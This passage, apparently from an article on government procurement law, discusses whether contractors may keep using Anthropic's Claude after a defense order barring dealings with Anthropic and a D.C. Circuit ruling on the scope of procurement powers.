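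In the meantime, contractors have to decide whether to keep using Claude. Hegseth's February order barred them from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the procurement powers described by the D.C. Circuit concern contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work. A contractor might therefore be able to keep Claude for unrelated customers, but it would need to prove that its work for them was separate from its work for the agency. Lawyers at Blank Rome, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. If the full court later rules for Anthropic, a contractor that had stopped would have to test and approve Claude again before using it.
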